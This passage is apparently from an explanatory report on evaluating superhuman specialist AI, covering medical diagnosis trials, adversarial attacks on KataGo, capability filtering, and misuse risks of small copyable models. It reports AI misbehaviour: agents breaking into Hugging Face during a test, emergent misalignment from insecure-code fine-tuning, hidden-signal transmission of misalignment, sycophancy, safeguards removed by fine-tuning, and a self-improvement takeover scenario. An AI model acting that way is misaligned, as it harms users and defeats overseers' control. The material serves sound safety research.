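The human comparison was much weaker. It used 21 physicians in the US and UK, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. Each worked alone, spent about 12 minutes per case and was not allowed to search for anything, because the published answers were online. They were right 20% of the time on average, and the best of them 41%, against 80 to 85.5% for MAI-DxO. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that doctors normally have textbooks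 and colleagues, and that 21 generalists were too few for broad conclusions. The first objection is stronger, because recruiting more generalists would have made their average more precise but wouldn't have brought it anywhere near 80%.

In the 2026 version, where the generalist physicians had reference materials, the system outscored them by about 47 points on the 304 journal cases and 33 points on 325 emergency department cases, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. The margin of error on its journal-case score is about 4 points, so chance in the choice of cases can't explain the 47-point lead. But the physicians again worked individually rather than in teams, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*.

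We therefore don't know whether the system outperforms a hospital. Nori and colleagues ask whether testers should compare such systems with individual physicians or with hospital-like teams. According to VirasoroVirtual's *La IA de Microsoft acertó el 83% de casos médicos complejos* (2026), Microsoft defines medical superintelligence as surpassing the best human health systems in reasoning and coordination throughout a patient's care. By that definition, the study didn't test for medical superintelligence.

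Microsoft could estimate how well a panel of doctors would do by counting the votes in the first study, without recruiting anyone. Its 21 physicians made 764 diagnoses on 56 cases, or nearly 14 per case. With hundreds of possible diseases, a vote can succeed even when most doctors are wrong. If four doctors correctly name sarcoidosis and ten others name ten different diseases, sarcoidosis wins. Microsoft could also compare the system with a specialist, because the journal's cases come from hospital conferences at which an invited doctor reasons towards a diagnosis. That doctor usually has all the findings at once, which makes the task easier, but a system that still did better would have passed a much harder test.

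The results also show that MAI-DxO itself accounts for little of the lead. OpenAI's GPT-5, with only a short prompt, got 78.9% of the journal cases right at an estimated $8,400 per case in tests and visits. VirasoroVirtual reports that MAI-DxO cut this cost by about $3,000 but raised accuracy by only four percentage points, with no clear improvement on the emergency cases. It helped a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, far more, raising its score from 46.4% to 69%. Even without MAI-DxO, Gemini scored higher than the generalists.

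A tester who reports cost per task has to decide which costs to include. In the first study, running the AI cost about 15 cents per case, far less than the medical tests it ordered. The physicians' choices cost an average of $2,963. The choices of one version of MAI-DxO cost less, $2,396, and it was right 79.9% of the time, so its lead didn't depend on ordering more tests.

The obvious next step is to test the system on real patients. Microsoft plans to run it alongside normal care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. Researchers at that hospital and Harvard Medical School have already tested an OpenAI model on actual emergency cases, including one in which it correctly explained a lupus patient's heart inflammation. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the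 model matched and often outperformed doctors. Those cases are better evidence about ordinary practice because they came from a hospital's records rather than a journal's selection of puzzles.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The mammography trial addressed a different question with a much stronger design. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to two breast-screening groups of almost equal size. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard. In the other, an AI system first estimated the risk of cancer, and high-risk scans went to two radiologists while the rest went to one. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

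| | AI and radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Cancers diagnosed between screenings are a valuable measure because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the scans. They include tumours that the readers missed and some that grew quickly afterwards. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the 95% interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be chance. The researchers had set out to show only that AI-supported screening was not much worse. They had decided beforehand that 20% more such cancers would be too many, so the upper limit of 18% narrowly met their standard. Earlier results from the trial had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading work. For a health service short of radiologists, equal results with that much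 less work would be a success.

The share of cancers found at screening rose by a statistically significant amount, without an increase in false alarms. But most of the rise reflects the 76 extra cancers found at screening. If the number diagnosed between screenings had stayed at 93, the share would still have risen to 338/431, or 78.4%. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding those does not help her. Longer follow-up should help to show how many would have caused harm.

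Two radiologists reading the same scan form a very small panel, which makes the trial one of the few large medical studies to use more than one expert as the human comparison. It still can't show that the AI outperforms the pair, because at least one radiologist also read each scan in the AI group. Testing that would require a third group of women whose scans only the AI read, and many doctors and patients would refuse to take part.

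### Answers that no expert can judge

All these tests had someone or something that could recognise a correct answer. A system far better than every expert will sometimes give answers that the experts would mark wrong, even if they didn't know who wrote them. A tester then needs a method that doesn't rely on anyone's opinion of the answer.

The proof checker Lean can verify a mathematical proof that is too long for anyone to read, but not that the theorem means what people think it means. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A detail like that could make a careless translation of a famous conjecture false, or far easier to prove than the original. Someone still has to read the statement closely, though it is usually much shorter than the proof. Software verification has the same weakness. An engineer can prove that a pump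 controller does exactly what its specification requires and later discover that the specification doesn't cover power cuts.

Experiments can test an answer that nobody can explain, as long as a laboratory can try it. A tester could ask the system and a team of chemists for 50 possible antibiotics each, then send all 100 in random order to a laboratory that doesn't know their origin. If 20 of the system's compounds kill the bacteria and five of the team's do, the system is better at finding compounds that kill bacteria in a dish. The test wouldn't show whether a compound damages the liver after a year. A compound might also fail because a technician prepared it badly, so the laboratory should repeat the tests and include some drugs already known to work.

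Forecasts can be marked by waiting. A common penalty, the Brier score, is

(p − o)²,

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a system gave 80% to an event that happened, its penalty is 0.04, while a panel that gave 60% has a penalty of 0.16. A single question shows very little, since events with an 80% probability fail to happen one time in five. Many questions may show less than they seem to, because one surprising election can decide fifty of them, much as one unusual tumour can fool nine doctors. Forecasts about 2060 come due too late to help, and skill at predicting next month's inflation may not carry over to them. A published forecast can even cause its own success, for example by starting a run on a bank.

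Testers can already check whether a system's related answers contradict each other, without knowing the correct answers. Suppose a system gives a 60% chance that a drug will win approval this year and, asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't. The two probabilities add up to 110% instead of 100%, so at least one must be wrong, even if no expert knows which.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to Leela, the chess program that beats grandmasters without a knight. They compared its evaluations of positions that must have the same value, such as a position and its mirror image. Most pairs matched closely, but in some the program judged the two very differently. No human player could reliably have told it which evaluation was right. (Leela remains far stronger than any person, so contradictions don't rule out superhuman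 performance. Whether an opponent can find and exploit such errors is a matter for adversarial tests.)

A system can easily be consistent without being right. One that gave 50% to both questions about the drug would pass the check, and so would a doctor who consistently applied the theory of the four humours. The check is more useful for comparing the system with the expert panel. The panel will also contradict itself when asked the same related questions, and if the system did so more often, it would be hard to argue that it outperforms the panel.

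## How would one test whether its skill is reliable and confined to its domain?

To test reliability, evaluators have to search deliberately for failures as well as count them on ordinary tasks. The Go program KataGo is far stronger than any professional in normal play, yet a program that loses to amateurs beat it in 97% of games. To test whether a skill is confined to its domain, evaluators have to try the system on other tasks, measure how little extra training it needs to do them well, and repeat the tests with the tools its users would have. Specialist systems made from broad language models will usually have other skills.

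### How a weak program beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary learned from its own moves in games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It had no access to KataGo's parameters, but it could run KataGo's network on any position, so its search could predict KataGo's likely replies.

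The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while it was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

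The researchers trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against an unpatched KataGo that examined 4,096 lines of play per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. KataGo's results improved only slowly with more search. At 10 million lines per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

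The adversary loses to amateur Go players, but people can copy its method. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough that a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the method against several other leading Go programs. Many professionals had trained with KataGo, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

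Whether the 2022 version of KataGo was superhuman therefore depends on what its opponents are allowed to know. It would beat any professional who had never heard of the ring trick, but would probably lose to a strong amateur who had practised it.

### Three defences

David Wu, KataGo's developer, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from ring positions. The original adversary then won none of its 50 games against a version from May 2023. After further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against that version, still with a ring.

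In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. The first was to train KataGo and an adversary alternately for nine rounds, so that KataGo could learn from each new attack. The second was to replace KataGo's usual type of network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer. If the usual type of network caused the weakness, replacing it should have removed the weakness.

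| Defender | Attack | Lines examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring, after more training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
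| Transformer | Ring with small groups inside, on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. Training the adversary took only 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo beat nearly every earlier adversary. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computation, won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 lines per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Combining the two types of network, as in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), may also help. Tseng and colleagues mention a hybrid that was harder to fool than an ordinary network of similar size, although ring positions could still fool it.

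They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that always faces an identical opponent is unlikely to explore unusual positions. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the program to defend against them, so a developer who could find attacks faster might be able to close most of the gaps.

Decoders, specialist programs that use measurements to identify a quantum computer's frequent errors, show the same pattern. In *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an attacking program fooled one decoder in 91.2% of attempts. Retraining the decoder cut this to 16.2%, but a newly trained attacker then found a different weakness.

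Go should be one of the easier games to defend, because the rules are fixed and an attacker can only place stones or pass. A language model, by contrast, accepts any text. Many specialist systems, such as weather forecasting models, have no opponent. Deliberate attacks matter most in work such as fraud detection, where people gain by finding the system's mistakes.

### Why a high average doesn't limit the worst case

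An average score depends on the mix of tasks in the test. Suppose a system reads 99.9% of chest scans correctly, but all its errors come from one model of scanner that produces one scan in a thousand. The system would misread every scan at a clinic that uses only that model.

Even for ordinary tasks, a clean record proves less than it seems to. Suppose a system completes 300 randomly chosen tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

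(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%.

A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1%, but not a rate of one in 200. A single failure would raise that limit to about 1.6%. With no failures in *n* trials, the limit is about 3/*n*, so showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 tasks would take about 30,000 failure-free trials.

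The limit also applies only to tasks chosen in the same way as those in the test. Suppose the ring position comes up in one ordinary game of Go in 100,000. A test of 300 ordinary games would miss it 99.7% of the time, and the limit of 1% would be correct for ordinary games. But an opponent who knows the trick can create the position in most games, so the limit doesn't apply to games against that opponent.

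A tester should therefore report both the failure rate on randomly chosen tasks, with its upper limit, and how often a determined attacker succeeded, with the attacker's budget and access. For the attacks, Tseng and colleagues suggest asking whether the system makes losing mistakes that a person wouldn't, how much computation an attacker needs, and whether the system can avoid the mistakes by computing for longer. After each repair, the tester needs to try a new attack, because the old one will usually fail whether or not the repair has fixed the underlying weakness.

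### Skills a model never learned

A specialist may be unable to do other tasks because it never learned them, or it may have skills that its developers have suppressed or that nobody uses. These cases can look the same in a short demonstration, but the difference matters because a user may be able to recover a suppressed or unused skill with little effort.

Stockfish learned only chess and can't accept questions about anything else. Mini-Enedina is a language model that was likewise trained on a single subject. Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues built it to calculate how rotating machine shafts bend, how much stress they bear and when they will wear out (*Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It uses Timoshenko beam theory, which allows for the distortion of a beam's cross-section as well as its bending. The researchers trained its 37.5 million parameters, starting from random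 values, on 60,000 artificial problems in Portuguese, each with a program that solves it and numerical results that their software had checked.

The model answered 6,000 new problems from the same generator. Every answer passed automatic checks of its structure and numbers, although 15% of its answers to the hardest problems did not end correctly. When Leitão Filho and colleagues then asked it about history, literature and general physics, it repeated itself and produced nothing coherent. They consider this safer than a general model's plausible mistakes because a user can see at once that the answer is useless.

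This informal test proves fairly little. The paper doesn't report the number of questions or any scores, and most of the topics it names have little to do with beams. An engineer is much more likely to ask Mini-Enedina about a flat plate than about a novel. If it responded with a neat calculation for a shaft instead, the engineer might not notice the mistake. Leitão Filho and colleagues say that the model cannot analyse plates, but a tester would want to see how it responds when asked to.

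The training data is better evidence that Mini-Enedina is narrow. It contains no history or literature, and at 2 bits per parameter the model could store only about 9 megabytes of information. But the data includes 60,000 Python programs, so the model could have picked up some programming skill. The results also don't show whether the model has superhuman ability, since it learned to reproduce the answers of existing software. No engineer assessed its work, and the researchers didn't compare the model with a general one fine-tuned on the same problems.

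### Skills that are suppressed or unused

The olympiad specialists SU-01 and QED-Nano started from models with broad training. Jain and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over what a model could already do, and that a little more training can restore an ability that seems lost. Removing the ability itself is difficult because, as Michaud and colleagues found, different skills often share neurons.

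A tester can start with a set of tasks outside the domain, some close to it and some remote. Each task should come in several formats, with a few worked examples, because a model that has a skill may still fail when the format is unfamiliar. A poor test can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a widely used four-choice biology test, where random guessing scores 25%. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

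The next test measures relearning, because a low score alone doesn't show whether the specialist lacks a skill or has it but doesn't display it. The tester trains the specialist on the skill and records how its score rises, then does the same with a similar model that never had the skill. If the specialist improves much faster, it probably had the skill all along.

O'Brien and colleagues ran this test on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained some on ordinary text and others on the same text without documents that might contain dangerous biology. They used a keyword list to flag suspicious documents. One version of the filter discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main collection, while another used a small model to recheck some of them. Filtering used less than 1% of the training computation, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

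The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject, and remained worse through 10,000 steps (parameter updates) of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after a model has learned the material, generally fail within a few hundred steps. One quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles. A business that adapted such a model to its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard accidentally.

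The result changed when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the input, as a search tool might. The filtered models could then use the passage, much as the unfiltered ones could. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of the subject, blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and a supplied passage. A tester should therefore repeat the tests with web search, a code interpreter and any other tools that users might connect. Some of the resulting ability comes from the tool, since a person could also search the web without the model, so the tester should compare a person who has only the search tool with one who also has the model.

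These experiments used small models and tested factual knowledge. They don't show how well filtering would work on a leading model, or on a skill that a model can assemble from other skills.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Hacking is such a skill, because anyone who can find and fix a bug in a program knows much of what it takes to exploit one. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried to reduce this skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that anyone can download. Moonshot removed cyberattack data from the training text and reinforcement learning exercises but kept general programming data, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*.

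*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports how well Moonshot's models found and exploited real software flaws in the company's tests. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% of the tasks. The released version of K3.1 Pro solved 81%, and a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which could matter in a long attack where every step has to succeed. But about five-sixths of the improvement over K3 (48 of 57 percentage points) came without the deleted material.

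The experiment can't show how well a model would hack if it had never seen such data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with further training, and K3 already had some hacking skill. A relearning test would also be useful. If a few hundred training steps on hacking exercises brought the score back to 90%, the cuts would hardly slow down anyone able to fine-tune the model, although they would still affect people who use it without fine-tuning.

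The result suggests that a model can't become very good at programming without also becoming good at some things that a developer who wants a narrow specialist would rather leave out.

### When narrow training changes behaviour elsewhere

Narrow training can also change how a model behaves in areas the training didn't cover. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. When asked about unrelated matters, the models sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans, or gave harmful advice. This is called emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions or its users' interests.

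In the original experiment, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of the misalignment disappeared when they fine-tuned a model on the same insecure code but with requests that presented it as material for a security course. So the code alone was not enough to cause the misalignment, and what the examples implied about their author's intentions seems to have mattered.

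*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this explanation. A model trained on varied writing has to represent what kind of author wrote a text, because careless and malicious authors continue their sentences differently. If fine-tuning shifts the model towards a malicious author, its answers could change on every subject. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the researchers found a pattern of internal activity that seemed to play this role before any fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. This is strong evidence for the explanation, though only in one model.

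The effect also occurs outside code. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice raised the share of its answers that were misaligned from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Someone who built a finance specialist from careless data and tested it only on finance could miss both changes.

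Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the change is also uneven, with some questions bringing out much more misalignment than others. They could partly predict which ones from the model's internal activity before any narrow fine-tuning. A tester could use such predictions to decide where to look first, but shouldn't rely on a handful of questions.

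A single misalignment rate can mislead for other reasons. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the rate for the same answers can shift substantially depending on which model judges them and what threshold it applies. A fine-tuned model may also give bad answers because it has become less capable. The paper's benchmark therefore measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, along with ability, coherence and refusals. It also pairs each harmful training set with a harmless one of the same type, which shows how much of the change comes from fine-tuning in general.

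The experiments that produced misalignment used flawed or harmful examples, so a specialist trained on correct proofs or sound beam calculations should be at much lower risk. But reading the training data doesn't always reveal such a problem. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any that contained a number with sinister associations, such as 666. A second model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned. The effect depends largely on the two models sharing a base model, so a specialist distilled from an unrelated teacher is less exposed. A developer who distils a specialist from a larger model should still test the finished specialist's behaviour outside its domain.

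## What could go wrong if such a system were small enough to copy?

The harm would depend mostly on the domain. Anyone can already download a superhuman chess program, and the main harm is cheating in online games. A system equally good at breaking into computers could do serious damage almost by itself, since the work is all done on computers. Someone using a biology system to cause harm would still need a laboratory, materials and practice. Small size makes any such system easier to steal, share and hide. It also puts the system outside the strictest current laws on powerful AI, which mostly apply above a certain amount of training computation.

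### Six abilities and what they need

Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI could use to take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 reading-group guide to the chapter of Bostrom's book that lists them, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. A criminal with a copy of a specialist system would need far less, but the list is useful for asking what one ability can achieve without the others.

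| Ability | What it could do alone | What else its user would need | Enough for serious harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement, or AI research | Design better AI systems | Chips, data and time for experiments | Only through the systems it helps to build |
| Strategy | Produce better plans | People or machines to carry them out | No |
| Persuasion | Change beliefs and win trust | An audience | Sometimes, as in fraud |
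| Hacking | Steal, spy and disable services | Internet access and a target with a flaw | Yes |
| Technology research | Produce designs | Laboratories, materials and factories | No |
| Economic productivity | Make money | Accounts, customers and open markets | Rarely |

A user can often substitute one ability for another. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader suggested that a superhuman persuader could talk AI researchers into helping it, and that a system with plenty of money and ordinary social skills could hire them. The system could get the money through hacking or business.

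Another reader worried about a trading program that made its owners trillions of dollars. Someone replied that the world would close the stock markets before it let one trader become that dominant, and would make people buy shares in person, on paper. That is probably right for trillions, but a fund that quietly made a few billion would not provoke that response.

The same discussion covered a narrow system used inside an existing organisation. A military already has troops and a hedge fund already has accounts, so either could use a superhuman planner immediately. The table's "no" for strategy therefore applies to a lone user but not to a military command.

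### Does danger require generality?

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that expertise in one dangerous field is enough for a disaster. The article accepts that some risks, such as people losing control of AI, depend on general systems. But because AI progress has been uneven, it predicts that the first society-wide harm will come from a system that is superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. The article is an opinion piece without data, but its argument applies to any harm that a shortage of expertise currently prevents.

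The usual reply is that other obstacles often prevent the harm. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had trained scientists, laboratories and a lot of money, but it also spent years trying to make biological weapons and killed nobody with them. The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a broader version of this point in response to Bostrom. Bostrom compares a superintelligence's advantage over people to a person's over a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant's over a mouse, since a much larger brain doesn't always bring much more power.

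The argument and the reply can both be right. Suppose that an attack requires expertise, materials, skilled hands and luck in avoiding the police, and that a typical plotter has a 10%, 10%, 20% and 20% chance of managing each. The chance of managing all four is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04%.

A specialist model that raised the first figure to 90% would raise the total to 0.36%. More than 99 attempts in 100 would still fail, as predicted in the reply. But if the model also led ten times as many people to try, the expected number of successful attacks would be 90 times as high. Copying has its largest effect on the number of people who try. The four chances may also be linked, because a good adviser could help a plotter with the practical work too.

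### Biology

Language models have become very good at answering biologists' practical questions. In 2025 the research organisation SecureBio and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to solve problems in a virology laboratory. Expert virologists correctly answered about 22% of the questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 correctly answered about 44% of the whole test.

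There is much less evidence that such answers help people do the work. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models for a series of laboratory tasks over eight weeks. About 5% of those with models (four people) completed the main sequence, compared with about 7% of those without (five people). With so few people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, and the group with models did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. Models have also improved a lot since then. Still, the result fits the view that a lack of practical skill was holding most of these novices back.

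A copied specialist biology model would be most dangerous in the hands of skilled people who already have a laboratory. Chin wrote in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (September 2025) that nobody had credibly claimed that AI models were suggesting previously unknown routes to biological weapons. That month, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported using genome models of about 7 billion parameters to design viruses that infect bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 worked. The models were compact and produced something new, but finding the 16 took a skilled team and a laboratory.

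### Cyberattack

Hacking depends far less on the physical world. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos, a general model that could find several flaws in a system and combine them into one attack. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's New AI Model?* (Fischer, 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company had not trained Mythos to focus on cybersecurity. The skill was a by-product of the model's general intelligence and general software ability.

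This leaves open whether a compact specialist could match Mythos. A program can usually check whether an attack worked, so reinforcement learning with checkable rewards should suit hacking as well as it suits writing fast graphics-processor programs. But a long attack also requires planning and knowledge of many kinds of software. The UK's AI Security Institute runs a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says no model finished the attack until testers allowed at least 30 million tokens. These were leading models, and there is no public evidence that a compact model can finish the attack.

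The most serious incident so far also involved large models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while they were supposed to be taking a test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). This is one executive's estimate, but if it is roughly right, compact models would increase the danger, because an 8-billion-parameter model could run on many of the hijacked computers, while a trillion-parameter model needs a data centre.

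Criminals already benefit from cheap models that are well short of superhuman. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks between September and November 2026, according to CyberScoop's "UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks". Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but otherwise not new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. So low cost can increase harm without any gain in skill. The finding doesn't show how much of the rise came from models small enough for a home computer.

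### Persuasion

Persuasion may be the field where model size matters least. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. A conversation with a leading model typically moved people's agreement by about ten points on a 100-point scale. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. With this training, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was about as persuasive as GPT-4o, a much larger model. The most persuasive models also made more false claims.

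Ten points is a large effect for one conversation, but the participants were paid to have it. Outside an experiment, a persuader first has to get people's attention and then compete with friends, newspapers and other persuaders. The effect also shrank over the following month. Fraud is a more immediate concern than elections, because a fraudster needs to convince only a few people out of thousands, and a compact model can talk to all of them for very little money.

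People can also be harmed when nobody intends to manipulate them. Transformer's article cites GPT-4o's extreme tendency to flatter and agree with users, which may have contributed to several suicides. OpenAI could withdraw or retrain that model because it ran on OpenAI's computers.

### AI research

Unlike a superb hacking model, which can still only hack, a model that was good only at designing and training AI systems could help its owner build one with every ability it lacks. Any safety that came from its narrowness would therefore be temporary. Bostrom's scenario for an AI takeover begins this way, with a system that becomes the main force behind its own improvement.

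AI already does a growing share of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can reproduce published research. The systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic used ratings from Claude models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports similar though less alarming evidence from OpenAI. It also reports fears that an AI could train a more powerful successor by itself as early as the summer of 2027.

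All this evidence comes from large general models. Little Dragon, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes fast programs for graphics processors, shows that a compact specialist can do a small part of the job. A compact model for the whole job could run on a desktop computer while proposing experiments, but testing the best ones at full scale would take thousands of processors. A stolen copy would therefore be worth most to a rival company or a government with a data centre. But if the model discovered a cheaper way to train models, that would matter to everybody else too, because it would make compact specialists in other fields easier to build.

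### What a 4-gigabyte file changes

A model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 4 gigabytes, about as much as a film, and can be copied over a 100-megabit home connection in a little over five minutes. A trillion-parameter model stored the same way takes up 500 gigabytes and would take 11 hours to copy, which gives security staff more time to notice. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated clusters to make the weights harder to steal. Isolation protects a small file as well as a large one, but only until an employee needs to use the model outside the cluster.

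A company that hosts a model can watch for suspicious requests, close accounts, improve the safeguards or switch the model off. In June 2026, the White House used export controls to force the shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as thezvi's *AI #173* recounts. None of these measures works on a downloaded copy, and its new owner can usually remove the safeguards with a little fine-tuning.

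Ordinary hardware would also be enough for long attempts. An 8-billion-parameter model might write 100 tokens a second on a gaming graphics card. At that speed, it would take about three and a half days to write the 30 million tokens that leading models needed for the British hacking test, and no one else could see the work. The small model would probably need more tokens than the large ones did, and it might not be able to finish at all.

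Compressing the model to 4 bits per parameter probably reduces how many facts it can hold. That should matter more in biology, where experts draw on very many facts, than in persuasion.

### Training far below the thresholds

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, so the total is

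6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23 operations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", and imposes its strictest duties on the developer. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, applies above 10^26 operations. Training the 8-billion-parameter model takes a fourteenth of the first amount and about 1/140 of the second. A thousand H100 processors at 40% of their top speed would finish the training in three weeks, which would cost about $1 million if each processor rented for $2 an hour.

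Turning the base model into a specialist adds almost nothing to the total. The table assumes one billion tokens of worked solutions from a teacher with 100 billion active parameters.

| Step | Operations | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the base model | 7.2 × 10^23 | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning on the solutions | 5 × 10^19 | Counts | Counts |
| Teacher writes the solutions | 2 × 10^20 | Counts, as synthetic data | Not mentioned |
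| Earlier training of the teacher | Perhaps 10^26 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The EU's rule, which comes from a recital to the Act, includes pre-training, synthetic data and fine-tuning in the total. California's law adds any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to the original training run. Neither text mentions the computation used to train the teacher, which is the largest item in the table. A distilled model can therefore stay far below the threshold while inheriting considerable ability from a model above it.

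Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies another developer's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the model above, that threshold would be 2.4 × 10^23 operations, several thousand times what the fine-tuning takes. But whoever trained the base model has some lighter duties, such as documentation, because the guidelines treat most language models trained with more than 10^23 operations as general-purpose models.

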